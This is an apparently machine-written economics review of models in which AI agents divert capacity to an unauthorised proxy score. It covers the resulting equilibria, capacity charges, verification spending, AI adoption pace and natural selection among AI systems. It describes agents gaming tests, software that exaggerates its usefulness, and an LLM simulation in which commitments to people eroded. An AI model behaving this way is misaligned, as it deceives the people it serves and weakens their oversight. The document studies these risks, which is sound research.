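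The agents have the same objective in all three columns. They divert more in the high-diversion equilibrium only because they expect other agents to do so. Even if every firm had a working off switch, no owner would have an individual reason to use it. A firm in this model cannot produce without useful AI, so an owner who switched off her agent would lose her remaining profit and leave the risk unchanged.

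Small forecasting errors die out near the low and high equilibria and grow near the middle one. If agents revised their forecasts as described above, the economy would move to the low equilibrium when they expected less than 35 per cent diversion and to the high one when they expected more.

These parameter values are extreme. The common loss destroys 99 per cent of output, and diverting a tenth of all capacity gives it a 39 per cent chance of happening. Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium whenever

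*ξ*(1 − *ρ*)(*A* + *b₀*) / [4(1 − γ)] < 1

In the example, the left-hand side is 1.7. If the loss were half of output, the left-hand side would be 0.86, and the economy would have a single equilibrium with less than 2 per cent of capacity diverted. The bad equilibrium therefore exists only if the loss is both very sensitive to diversion and close to total. Pinter asked language models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply a single equilibrium with little diversion.

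### Small changes and large jumps

The number of equilibria also depends on the weight *ψ* that agents place on the proxy score. With the other values unchanged, Pinter finds that zero diversion is the only equilibrium when *ψ* is below about 0.0167. Between about 0.0167 and 0.020, a high-diversion equilibrium exists alongside the zero-diversion one. Above 0.020, even the low equilibrium involves some diversion, and above about 0.0272, only the high-diversion equilibrium remains.

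The table follows the low and high equilibria across these thresholds.

| Weight on the proxy score (*ψ*) | Diversion in the low equilibrium | Diversion in the high equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0150 | 0% | None exists |
| 0.0180 | 0% | 79% |
| 0.0230 | 3% | 87% |
| 0.0270 | 12% | 90% |
| 0.0275 | None exists | 91% |

Pinter does not model how an economy moves from one equilibrium to another, so any account of movement through this table is an inference. A natural assumption is that the economy stays at the equilibrium closest to its previous one for as long as that equilibrium exists. In that case, diversion could rise gradually through the values in the low column as successive AI systems placed slightly more weight on the proxy score. Raising that weight from 0.0270 to 0.0275, an increase of less than 2 per cent, would then take diversion from 12 per cent of capacity to 91 per cent.

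Going back to 0.0270 would not undo the jump, because a high equilibrium exists at that weight too. The weight would have to fall below 0.0167, about 39 per cent less than the level at which the jump occurred. Before the jump, the loss was gradual, and people could have reversed each step by restoring the previous weight.

Anyone who could measure diversion would have some warning of a jump. Diversion rises from 3 to 12 per cent as the weight goes from 0.023 to 0.027, far faster than the weight, because Γ approaches 1 near the threshold. Under the same assumption about forecasts, though, diversion could also jump with no change in the weight. At a weight of 0.023, this would happen if agents started to expect more than 35 per cent diversion.

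All of this requires agents to respond to the risk of a future disaster and to judge how much other firms' agents are diverting. An agent trained on last quarter's profits would respond only after losses appeared in the accounts, which could make the loop slower and weaker than the model implies.

### Automation can weaken the wage's role and still reduce diversion

The wage restrains diversion partly because firms need workers to make use of AI, so automation might remove the restraint. Pinter tests this with a version of the model in which doubling both labour and useful capacity exactly doubles output. In this version, the exponent ℓ is both the share of tasks that still require people and the labour share. Pinter lowers ℓ while holding installed capacity, the supply of labour and the agents' objective fixed.

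| Labour share | Capacity diverted | Output | Wage | Probability of a common loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 11.4% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.5% |
| 0.60 | 8.6% | 103.2 | 95.3 | 4.2% |
| 0.55 | 6.6% | 105.4 | 89.2 | 3.2% |

With these returns to scale, an individual firm's marginal profit no longer depends on how much useful capacity it has, so scarcity now restrains diversion only through the wage. This restraint weakens as the labour share falls. When people expect to keep less of their income, agents divert more, and the fall in the wage offsets about 14 per cent of that increase at a labour share of 0.65 but only about 9 per cent at 0.55.

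Diversion falls anyway, because AI can now do more of the firm's tasks. If agents kept diverting 11.4 per cent of capacity, the marginal profit from useful work would be about a third higher than before the change, so they have more to lose by neglecting that work.

The effect on people's influence differs between owners and workers. Owners can use 93 per cent of their computing capacity instead of 89 per cent, and their income before any loss rises by about 35 per cent. Workers' wages fall by 11 per cent, and their share of income also falls. The lower risk of a common loss offsets less than half a percentage point of the fall in wages, so a household that owns no shares is clearly worse off.

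Pinter points out that automation could also encourage firms to install more capacity, which could cancel the fall in diversion. The agents' objective might also come to place more weight on passing tests if automation removed the staff who used to notice when software merely passed them. An increase of about a third in *ψ* would bring diversion back to 11.4 per cent at the lower labour share.

### What if the agent's objective leaves out profit?

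Prices can influence the agent only through the profit term in its objective. Without that term, the agent would divert everything at any wage. Halving the weight on profit has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling *ψ*. In the example with three equilibria, that would raise *ψ* from 0.023 to 0.046, where only the high-diversion outcome exists.

Pinter includes profit in the agent's objective because a firm's revenue might pay for the agent's computing budget. This reasoning fits a trading agent funded by its returns better than a coding agent rewarded for passing tests. The model also assumes the agent has the information it needs to compare the two terms in its objective, including what useful work would earn and how many workers the owner will hire. Getting an accurate measure of the owner's interests into the objective is a large part of the alignment problem, so prices can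 restrain the agent only if its designers have already had some success with that problem.

Even an agent that cares a lot about profit serves people well only if profitable work is what they want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers AI agents that buy goods on people's behalf. If these agents make mistakes, people may get the wrong goods, and prices could stop reflecting how much people want one good relative to another. A high marginal profit could then draw capacity back from the unauthorised task into profitable work that few people value. This cannot happen in the one-sector model because it has a single good and no AI shoppers.

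### Many small agents or one large controller

The model treats each agent as too small to affect the market, but many firms may buy their AI from the same provider. Pinter therefore considers a controller that directs the agents of a share *α* of all firms and maximises the sum of their objectives. It stops diverting where

*ψ* / (*b₀* + *b*) = *m* × (γ*Y*/*a*) × [1 − ℓ*α* + *α*(1 − ℓ)*ea*/γ]

where *Y* is total output and γ*Y*/*a* is the marginal profit from useful capacity at the market wage. If *α* is close to zero, the bracket equals 1 and the condition is the same as before. A larger controller takes two further effects into account. More useful work pushes up the wages that all its clients pay, which makes useful work less attractive. But more diversion puts all its clients' profits at risk, which makes useful work more attractive.

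With the risk held constant and ℓ = 0.4, a single controller of every firm would divert as much as small agents whose weight on the proxy score was two-thirds higher. Market power therefore turns the wage from a restraint into a reason to divert. When the risk responds, market power can have the opposite effect. Near the low-diversion equilibrium in the earlier example, a little more concentration would reduce diversion, because the concern for clients' profits is far stronger than the concern for wages. Which effect dominates depends mainly on how dangerous diversion is.

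### Could owners simply control the capacity?

In the model, the owner knows the agent's objective but cannot rewrite it or enforce how the agent uses its capacity. This is a strong assumption, since many firms already log what their software does. Pinter relaxes it in an extension that lets owners pay for verification, which lowers *ψ*.

The order of events matters little for diversion. If the owner hires before the agent allocates capacity, she has an extra reason to hire, because more workers make useful AI more productive and so discourage diversion. But all firms compete for the same workers and bid up the wage. This shifts income from owners to workers and leaves the possible levels of diversion, output and risk unchanged.

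*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption about control. In its definition of a competitive equilibrium, the principal is charged for all the resources an AI delegate uses, and for any cost that arises because the delegate's objective differs from the principal's welfare. In Pinter's model, an owner loses the profit from her own diverted capacity but pays nothing for the risk her agent creates for other firms. Good accounting could show what the agent used, but somebody would still have to estimate the harm to everyone else and charge her for it.

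Markets could also put pressure on owners and developers, which could work even if the agent gave no weight to profit. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes insurance, auditing, procurement rules and due diligence by investors as incentives for responsible AI development. For instance, an insurer could charge more for an agent that tends to game its tests, and a large customer could refuse to buy from firms that use it. These pressures require someone outside the firm to detect diversion, whereas the wage changes whether or not anybody detects it.

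### A proxy score that survives the disaster

The risk loop exists only because a common loss reduces profit by more than it reduces the proxy score. Pinter's reason is that a coding agent can earn credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. He also works out what happens if the score bears a fraction *v* of the exposure that profit does. The agent then behaves as though people expected to keep

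*m* / [1 − *v*(1 − *ρ*)*q*]

of their income. At *v* = 0 this is the original model. At *v* = 1 it equals 1 at every level of diversion, and the risk loop disappears.

In the example with three equilibria, all three remain if the score bears a quarter of the exposure. If it bears half, only the low-diversion equilibrium remains, with about 2 per cent of capacity diverted. Diversion can still endanger other people in that case, but the danger no longer leads to more diversion.

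The bad equilibrium is harder to believe in because it requires a loss that destroys nearly all of the economy's output yet barely affects the agent's score. A disaster on that scale would probably interrupt the power supply, the data centres and the tests. The assumption that the score is barely affected would hold if the score were recorded before the disaster, but then the agent would also have to count profit that arrives only afterwards. The assumption is easier to accept for milder losses, but those are less likely to produce several equilibria.

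The logarithmic form of the score matters less. Pinter finds that agents divert at least as much if the marginal score declines more slowly, and that other forms can also have several equilibria.

### Why some capacity always stays useful

No agent in the baseline model diverts all of its capacity. Because a firm cannot produce without useful AI, the marginal profit from useful capacity rises without limit as that capacity approaches zero, and at some point exceeds the marginal proxy score. Pinter acknowledges that this result follows from the production function. The model therefore cannot be used as evidence that markets would prevent complete diversion.

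Real firms usually have some fallback. Suppose that staff and older software could do the work of a fifth of the AI capacity, so that output depends on *a* + 0.2 instead of *a*. With the other values from the three-equilibrium example, full diversion becomes an equilibrium. If all the AI capacity has gone to the unauthorised task, returning the first unit to useful work adds an expected 0.012 to profit but lowers the agent's proxy score by 0.021. Output before any loss is 0.72 at full diversion, compared with 0.66 in the original high-diversion equilibrium, because the fallback keeps firms running. However, the fallback also reduces what firms gain from regaining AI capacity, and that gain is too small to draw the capacity back.

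## Would firms build too much AI capacity, and which policies help?

The results on market prices took each firm's AI capacity as fixed. Pinter adds an earlier stage in which owners decide how much to install. In an economy with one sector, people would be better off if every firm installed a little less, but with two sectors, a cut in the wrong one makes them worse off. The model measures welfare by household consumption, now and later. A policy can raise welfare by this measure while leaving people's share of computing capacity almost unchanged.

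### Why the owner's return differs from society's

Households start with an endowment, pay *κA*²/2 to install capacity *A*, and consume the rest. Later they receive all wages and profits, less whatever a common loss destroys. An owner weighs the installation cost against the extra profit, allowing for the part of the new capacity that her own agent will divert. She takes the wage and the probability of a common loss as given because one firm is too small to change either. But both change when all firms expand together, which creates a gap between private and social returns. Pinter divides this gap into three terms.

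The price term comes from the wage. Expansion raises the demand for labour and bids up the wage, so useful work earns less profit and agents divert more of the new capacity than owners expected. The higher wage only transfers income from owners to workers, and the loss to people as a whole comes from the extra diversion. With the risk held constant, an extra unit of capacity in every firm raises output by the proportion

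γ / [*a* + (1 − γ)(*b₀* + *b*)]

whereas an owner who expands alone expects extra profit, as a proportion of output, of

γ / [*a* + (1 − *r*)(*b₀* + *b*)], with *r* = γ/(1 − ℓ)

Since *r* is larger than γ, the owner's figure is the higher of the two.

The incentive term comes from the risk loop, in which agents divert even more when a common loss becomes more likely. The direct-risk term is the greater chance that people lose part of what the economy produces.

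Pinter proves that if agents divert some capacity and the feedback gain Γ is below 1, so that the risk loop dies out, all three terms are negative. A small coordinated cut in capacity then raises welfare. If Γ is above 1, a small increase raises welfare instead. The second case occurs at the unstable middle equilibrium in the earlier example, which is a poor basis for policy. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, the three terms would be zero and the market would install the right amount of capacity.

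In the one-sector example, the market installs exactly 1 unit of capacity. Agents divert 34 per cent of it, and there is a 6.6 per cent chance of losing half of all income. An owner expects her agent to divert 31 per cent of an additional unit. If all firms add a unit, the diverted share is 35 per cent once wages adjust and 36 per cent once the risk adjusts too. The table shows how much each of the three terms reduces the benefit of that unit, in units of household utility.

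| | Value of one more unit of capacity |
|---|---|
| Benefit the owner expects | 0.200 |
| Price term | −0.012 |
| Incentive term | −0.003 |
| Direct-risk term | −0.044 |
| Benefit to society | 0.141 |
| Installation cost | 0.200 |

Three-quarters of the gap comes from the direct risk. Welfare is highest at a capacity of about 0.86, where the chance of a common loss is 5.7 per cent. Output is 3 per cent lower there than under the market's choice, but lower installation costs raise current consumption by 2.6 per cent. Together, the changes in risk, output and current consumption are worth about as much to households as 0.2 per cent more consumption at both dates.

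The cut does little for people's influence over the remaining capacity, since agents still divert 34.0 per cent of it, compared with 34.3 per cent before. The cut also hurts anyone who lives on wages alone. Wages fall by 3 per cent along with output, and the lower risk makes up for less than a quarter of that loss. The gain goes to households that would otherwise have paid for the installation.

The price term depends on when firms hire. If owners commit to a workforce before their agents allocate capacity, the owners account for how extra workers discourage diversion, and the price term disappears. The two risk terms remain negative, so a small cut still helps.

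### How a second sector can reverse the result

Suppose a final product combines software with consumer devices, and both industries use AI agents. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so useful work there earns more and software agents move some of their existing capacity back to it. Meanwhile, device agents divert part of their new capacity. Total diversion falls if software agents return more capacity than device agents newly divert.

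In Pinter's numerical example it is larger, because the two kinds of agent behave very differently. Software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity, while device agents divert 0.25 per cent because they almost immediately run out of worthwhile ways to raise their proxy score. An extra unit of software capacity adds 0.634 units to total diversion and lowers welfare by 0.066. An extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by 0.021 units and raises welfare by 0.011, so the market installs too little device capacity.

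About 94 per cent of the welfare gain from devices comes from the price term. Device makers do not count the useful work that their expansion creates in software firms. Lower risk contributes very little to the gain.

If Γ is below 1, expansion in a sector whose agents already divert reduces total diversion exactly when

*K* × *θ* > *b₀* + *b*

Here *θ* is the percentage by which final output rises when useful capacity in that sector rises by 1 per cent. *K* measures how strongly agents across the economy respond to a change in expected income. For devices, the left side is about 0.010 and the right side is about 0.001. The condition cannot hold in every sector at once. Whenever agents divert anything, expanding at least one sector increases total diversion.

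Pinter repeated the calculation for 27 combinations of the weights that agents place on their proxy scores. A small expansion of device capacity raised welfare in 25 combinations but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 where welfare rose, the gain in useful production outweighed the extra risk.

The reversal also requires the two goods to be fairly poor substitutes. If buyers can easily replace software with devices, the price of software rises too little to offset the higher wages that software firms must pay, and those firms' agents divert more. This happens once the elasticity of substitution between the goods exceeds 1 + 1/ℓ, which is 3.5 in the example. At or above that value, a small coordinated cut in either sector's capacity raises welfare if agents in that sector divert and Γ is below 1.

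### Charging firms for capacity

A government could discourage investment by charging firms for each unit of AI capacity they install and returning the revenue to households. Firms pay the charge before the agents make their choices, so it affects agents only through the amount of capacity. The first four columns below give the change per unit of charge, starting from no charge. The last column gives the welfare effect, as an equivalent change in consumption, of a charge equal to 10 per cent of the average marginal installation cost.

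| Charge on | Software capacity | Device capacity | Total diversion | Welfare | Welfare effect of the 10% charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 | +0.078% |
| Devices | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 | −0.032% |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 | +0.047% |

A charge on devices does harm because it shrinks the industry whose growth draws software agents back to useful work. A charge on both industries still helps, because the benefit of less software capacity exceeds the harm from less device capacity. It achieves about three-fifths of the gain from charging software alone, and the government doesn't have to know which industry is causing the problem. Charging one industry chosen at random would produce an average gain of 0.023 per cent, half the gain from charging both.

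All these gains are small. The common charge of 10 per cent lowers the chance of a common loss from 2.07 to 2.00 per cent, and households consume slightly more now and slightly less later. A charge could be more valuable if the risks are larger, but there is little evidence on their size. The central answers Pinter got from language models imply a loss probability between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent a year, while two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied imply about 68 and 83 per cent. Nobody has yet estimated these quantities from data.

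A regulator who could observe only total diversion might also misjudge the danger. Suppose a unit of diverted capacity is ten times as dangerous in devices as in software. A small expansion of device capacity then reduces total diversion but makes a common loss slightly more likely. Welfare still rises, because useful production grows enough to compensate. Pinter therefore treats the charges as illustrations and warns that setting real rates for each sector would require precise calibration.

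### Paying for verification

Owners can also spend money to make their agents more reliable. In this extension, an owner chooses an amount *s* of verification. Hidden tests, for example, make it harder to earn credit for software that doesn't work. Verification reduces the weight on the proxy score to *ψ* × e^(−*s*) and costs *κₛs*²/2.

When common losses are impossible, firms buy slightly too much verification, even though safer agents benefit everyone. Each owner expects verification to yield more useful work at the current wage. But when all firms verify more, the wage rises, useful work becomes less profitable, and agents return less capacity to it than the owners expected. When common losses are possible, verification also reduces losses and gives other firms' agents better incentives. Owners ignore both benefits, which may or may not outweigh the wage effect. They do in Pinter's numerical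 example, where the wage effect lowers the value of an extra unit of verification by 0.006 and the two benefits raise it by 0.024, for a net gain of 0.018.

Moving money from capacity to verification works better. Suppose firms cut capacity just enough to pay for the extra checks. If the risk stayed the same, agents would do as much useful work as before, and diversion would fall by the full amount of the cut. But the risk also falls, so useful work increases. Pinter proves that a small shift of this kind raises welfare whenever diversion endangers everyone, Γ is below 1 and owners start from their own best choice of capacity and verification. In the example, the gain is 0.037 per unit of verification, about twice the gain from buying more verification without changing capacity.

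This policy also changes who directs the capacity. Raising *s* by 0.1 lowers the weight on the proxy score by about 10 per cent, and firms can free the resources for this by installing 4.5 per cent less capacity. The diverted share then falls from 37 to about 34 per cent. The one-sector capacity cut was proportionally three times as large but changed that share by only 0.3 percentage points.

Getting firms to make the shift is a practical difficulty. A subsidy for verification would lead them to change both choices, probably in different proportions from those in the proof, and Pinter does not calculate its effect. The formula also assumes that checks stay as effective as when firms bought them, even if agents learn to recognise hidden tests.

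### One controller for many firms

A controller that directs many firms' agents considers its effect on both wages and risk, and these two considerations have opposite effects on diversion. Competition policy for AI providers could therefore increase or reduce it.

With the parameter values that Pinter uses for this extension, if common losses are impossible, small independent agents divert 33 per cent of capacity and a single controller of all firms diverts 49 per cent, so breaking up the provider would help. If diverting a tenth of all capacity instead creates a 9.5 per cent chance of losing half of income, the small agents divert 38 per cent and the single controller diverts only 24 per cent. Breaking up the provider would then do harm.

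In the first economy, the controller's wage savings are a transfer from workers to its clients, so they don't raise total human income. Even where concentration lowers diversion, one controller decides how every firm's agents use their capacity, which the model cannot represent as a loss of influence.

### Recovery after a loss

In the versions above, firms invest only once. Pinter also studies an economy that lasts indefinitely. Households save a constant fraction of their income to install the next period's AI capacity, and capacity wears out completely each period.

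The economy starts with 1 unit of capacity. Agents divert 10 per cent of it, and the chance of a common loss is 4.88 per cent. A loss then destroys 20 per cent of income. Households save 20 per cent less, so the next period begins with 0.8 units. Useful capacity is now scarcer and earns more, and agents divert only 7.5 per cent of the smaller stock. The chance of another loss falls to 2.97 per cent. If none occurs, capacity recovers to about 0.93 units in the following period and 0.98 in the one after, and diversion and risk return towards their old levels.

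A disaster reduces the capacity that caused it, and the economy then returns to where it began. People do not lose influence from one period to the next, so the model does not support the idea of cumulative erosion. Even an unbroken run of losses would not push capacity below 0.70.

The model makes recovery easy by assuming that households own all the capacity throughout, that a loss never destroys more than a fifth of income, and that neither productivity nor the agents' objective changes. If higher productivity made the normal stock of capacity ten times larger, the same equations imply that agents would divert about 11 per cent of it, hardly more than before, but the chance of a loss in each period would be about 43 per cent. The chance rises because risk in the model depends on the total amount diverted, regardless of the size of the economy. Risk may rise much more slowly if larger economies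 also have more backups and separate networks.

### When people choose the pace

In Pinter's model, the danger comes from what AI agents do with their capacity. Other economists leave out the agents and ask how fast people should adopt a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. According to Markus Academy's (2023) notes on a talk Jones gave about the model, a planner chooses how intensively to use AI, which can be thought of as the number of years it is used. Each year of use raises consumption and adds to the probability of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption. According to a short summary, The Digital Speaker's *AI*, if AI made incomes grow by 10 per cent a year and carried a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe,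 people might accept a one-in-three chance of disaster in return for a fifty-fold rise in income.

A simple calculation shows where a figure like that can come from. Suppose AI runs for *t* years, humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01*t*), and consumption grows to e^(0.1*t*) times its starting level. Suppose also that people initially value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, and that utility rises with the logarithm of consumption. The best choice is then to run AI for 40 years, which makes survivors 55 times richer and carries a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, with utility equal to a constant minus 1/consumption, the best choice is 4.5 years, which makes survivors 57 per cent richer and carries a 4 per cent risk. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how much very rich people would gain from becoming richer, which is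 hard to measure at incomes nobody has experienced.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly a planner should adopt a new technology whose risks are uncertain. The technology could raise productivity in many sectors, but it may also cause serious damage, and sectors that have adopted it may be unable to go back. Waiting gives the planner time to learn how likely that damage is. They conclude that adoption should be gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and speeding up as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

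They also find that faster growth can justify slower adoption, if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Suppose that adopting this year instead of next would add 10 units of output. By next year, society will know whether the technology is dangerous. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is, in which case early adopters would suffer damage of 90 units, increased by the percentage growth in the technology's productivity over the year. With growth of 5 per cent, the expected damage is 9.45 units, less than the gain in output, so early adoption is better. With growth of 20 per cent, it is 10.8 units, so waiting is better. Society gives up only this year's gain by waiting, because it can still adopt the improved technology next year if it proves safe.

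Growth has the opposite effect in the calculation based on Jones's model. If AI raised consumption by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, the planner would use it for 70 years instead of 40 under logarithmic utility, and for 5.5 years instead of 4.5 under the more cautious alternative. That planner learns nothing by waiting, and extinction kills the same number of people however productive AI has become. Someone who expects a few years of testing to reveal most of the danger has reason to follow Acemoglu and Lensman. If waiting would not reveal the danger until it was too late, the choice would be more like the one in Jones's model.

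The models also support different policies. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt the technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage they cause, and that a uniform rule across sectors helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively propose combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Pinter also finds that uniform charges achieve only part of the possible gain, but his reason is that sectors affect one another through prices. Restricting device makers might seem justified by the diversion within their own firms, yet increase diversion across the economy.

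People keep control of the pace in both planning models. Irreversible adoption comes closest to people losing the power to correct course, but Acemoglu and Lensman assume it from the outset, so it doesn't result from anything an AI system does. The present industry is also less coordinated than a single planner would be. Pinter cites *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) for the trade-off between speed and safety in developing AI. In a race, a developer who pauses for a year of testing loses that year, while rivals also learn from the results and may take the lead. Each developer could then prefer to continue even if all of them would be better off stopping together.

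## Does competition among AI systems favour those that serve people?

The agents in Pinter's model keep one objective throughout, so prices can change only how they pursue it. Over a longer period, the mix of objectives can change even if no system changes its own. If the AI systems that gain the most resources also leave the most copies, their objectives become more common. Researchers have recently modelled this process as natural selection to study whether systems that serve people would survive it. Most of these models track which kinds of system spread, and one also tracks the share of output that people receive.

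### How objectives spread

Natural selection occurs wherever copies inherit differences that affect how many further copies they leave, even if none of them wants to reproduce. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that AI increasingly fits this description. Models multiply when developers deploy them widely or train new models on their output, training introduces variation, and the resulting systems compete for computing power.

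Suppose that 1 per cent of AI systems do nothing for people and therefore multiply 2 per cent faster than the others in each period. At the start there are 99 other systems for each of these. That ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.02 every period, so the faster variant reaches half the population after

ln 99 / ln 1.02 ≈ 232 periods.

The change is easy to miss early on because the variant's share reaches only 10 per cent after 121 periods. With a 20 per cent advantage, its share would reach 50 per cent in about 25 periods.

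The timescale depends on how long a period is. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which they estimate takes three months to a year. At that pace, 232 periods last between 58 and 232 years, which leaves people plenty of time to notice and respond. A program that copied itself every day would complete 232 periods in under eight months.

The arithmetic assumes that serving people slows a system's growth. If customers pay for good service and the money buys more computing power, serving people could speed up growth instead. The models differ mainly in what they assume about how serving people affects growth.

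### Software that promotes itself

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies AI agents that evolve in an economy with many separate producers. As Chassang describes it in *Interactive Alignment* (2026), people remain in charge, but prices need not reflect what each agent adds to production. This makes agents that promote themselves hard to police, and alignment fails because the output of final goods collapses.

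Suppose, hypothetically, that one scheduling program adds 100 units to a firm's output and appears to add 100. Another adds 60 but puts the rest of its effort into looking useful, so it appears to add 110. Firms that judge by appearances install the second program, and its copies replace the first. The output each program adds falls by 40 per cent, although every firm chose freely and could still switch back. People lose welfare before they lose any formal control. Accurate measurement would solve the problem, but firms often lack it.

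### Can AI systems police one another?

Chassang removes human control and asks whether AI agents could discipline one another. Half of the agents run barley farms and the rest run hops farms. In each round, every barley farm meets a random hops farm, and they brew beer if both agree to trade. Each farm then divides its beer between people and its own expansion. Some farms die every round, and copies of surviving farms replace them. A farm's chance of filling a vacant place is proportional to what it invested in expansion, so any beer it sends to people slows its growth.

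A written constitution guides each agent, and agents can read their partners' constitutions before they trade. The simplest constitution describes an altruist, which sends half its beer to people and trades with anyone. A selfish farm keeps everything, so it invests twice as much. If 40 per cent of farms die each round, as in Chassang's simulations, and chance and mutation are ignored, selfish farms that start at 1 per cent of the population become the majority in round 15.

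Altruistic enforcers also share, but they refuse to trade with farms that don't. A lone selfish farm among them finds no partner and dies out. But suppose a mutation produces a farm that shares its beer but trades with anyone. As long as every farm shares, the mutant does exactly as well as the enforcers, and its numbers can drift upwards. Selfish farms can later trade with these mutants and spread. Enforcers could also refuse partners that trade with anyone, but the population could lose that rule in the same way. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules keeps a population stably aligned.

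Norm enforcers avoid this problem by refusing to trade with any partner that is less demanding than they are, including one that enforces this rule less strictly. A weakened copy immediately loses its trading partners, so a few such mutants cannot spread.

The protection fails if selfish farms become numerous. Norm enforcers trade only with each other, so selfish farms can trade only among themselves. Suppose norm enforcers send half their beer to people. If selfish farms make up a fraction *u* of the population, each invests *u* on average, and each norm enforcer invests half of 1 − *u*. The two amounts are equal when *u* is one-third. Selfish farms therefore start winning once they exceed a third of the population, so norm enforcers need more than two-thirds to stay ahead.

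In a finite population, either type can cross that threshold by chance. Chassang's formulas imply that in a population of ten, a single selfish mutant has about a 1 in 38 chance of taking over from norm enforcers, while a single norm enforcer has about a 1 in 19,683 chance of taking over from selfish farms. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population consists of norm enforcers only about 0.2 per cent of the time. That share is smaller in larger populations.

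Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic norm enforcer, which applies its principles only when there are enough others like it. While pragmatic enforcers are a minority, they behave like selfish farms, trading with anyone and sending people nothing. Once they form a majority, they refuse to trade with outsiders, and when the majority is large enough, they also share their beer with people. If they share at most half their beer, and only when they exceed two-thirds of the population, they never grow more slowly than selfish farms. Under the same assumptions about mutation, and with selfish farms as the only rivals, the population then consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. People do well in those periods but receive nothing whenever pragmatic enforcers are a minority.

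### What happened when a language model ran the farms

Chassang also simulated the game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making all the decisions. Each run lasted 100 rounds and had 100 farms, all starting with the same constitution. After every round, the model revised each farm's constitution in light of that farm's results. For each farm, there was a one-in-four chance that the model would first rewrite one principle from scratch. The table gives averages over ten runs for each starting constitution.

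| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

None of the constitutions lasted. Under the first three, which began with a promise to return at least half the beer, people's share averaged about 6 per cent over the final 20 rounds. Pragmatic enforcement kept the share higher throughout, but the share still declined. Late in the runs, many constitutions still mentioned people or required some sharing. The promises to people gradually weakened, acquired conditions or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best. Each constitution was also the farm's only memory and had room for just ten principles.

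The results for norm enforcers show that people's share of resources can rise without much improvement in their welfare. Compared with ordinary enforcement, norm enforcement raised people's share by five percentage points but gave them almost no extra beer, because the farms turned down so many productive trades.

The simulation combines two possible causes of the decline: farms that shared less won more new farms, and the language model rewrote constitutions with productivity in mind. A run that copied farms at random would show how much of the decline comes from rewriting alone. Chassang's robustness checks instead varied the language model and how it selected principles to rewrite. Pragmatic enforcement gave people the largest share in every check, but norm enforcers did slightly worse than ordinary enforcers in one check, which had a single run per constitution. Chassang set the rates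 of death and rewriting high to save computing costs, so the speed of the decline is not a forecast.

These rules also require agents to see one another's real principles. A published constitution is weak evidence if nobody can verify that it governs each decision. Chassang notes that agents can discipline one another only if production stays decentralised. A single firm that grew its own barley and hops would have no partner that could refuse to trade with it.

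### When people can reward service

People in the farming game cannot reward the farms that help them, but in Lo and Zhao's model people can reward AI systems. Each system can either spend all its resources on copying itself or use a fraction *c* of them to serve people. The reward consists of resources such as data, hardware or capital, worth *B* on the same scale.

People sometimes reward the wrong systems. They reward a system that serves them with probability *s*, and one that doesn't with probability 1 − *s*. The difference between these probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is 0 if people reward at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. Serving people has a cost *c* but earns a system an extra *rB* on average. If *rB* is at least as large as *c*, selection favours systems that always serve. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, which predicts that animals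 will help relatives when the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the cost.

In the following example *c* is 0.1 and *B* is 1, and people become less accurate.

| | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reward for a system that serves | 60% | 52.5% |
| Chance of a reward for a system that doesn't | 40% | 47.5% |
| Extra reward for serving, *rB* | 0.20 | 0.05 |
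| Cost of serving, *c* | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Relative number of copies from a system that serves | 1.500 | 1.425 |
| Relative number of copies from a system that doesn't | 1.400 | 1.475 |

At *r* = 0.2, systems that serve people multiply 7 per cent faster than the others, and would grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 67 cycles. At *r* = 0.05, the systems that don't serve people multiply 3.5 per cent faster, and would make the same climb in about 133 cycles. The burden of serving and the size of each reward are the same in both columns, but at *r* = 0.05 people don't recognise service well enough for the systems that provide it to win.

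A smaller reward has a similar effect. If *r* stays at 0.2 but *B* falls from 1 to 0.25, *rB* again drops to 0.05. People fund the rewards from their share of resources, so a smaller share can limit the rewards as well as their consumption. If the share fell far enough, selection would disfavour the systems that serve people, which could reduce the share further. Lo and Zhao do not model people's income, so this feedback is an inference from their result.

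### Shocks and misdirected help

Service can sometimes survive even when *rB* is less than *c*. AI systems from the same family share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect all of them. If people then restore mainly the systems that served them, service acts as insurance against such failures.

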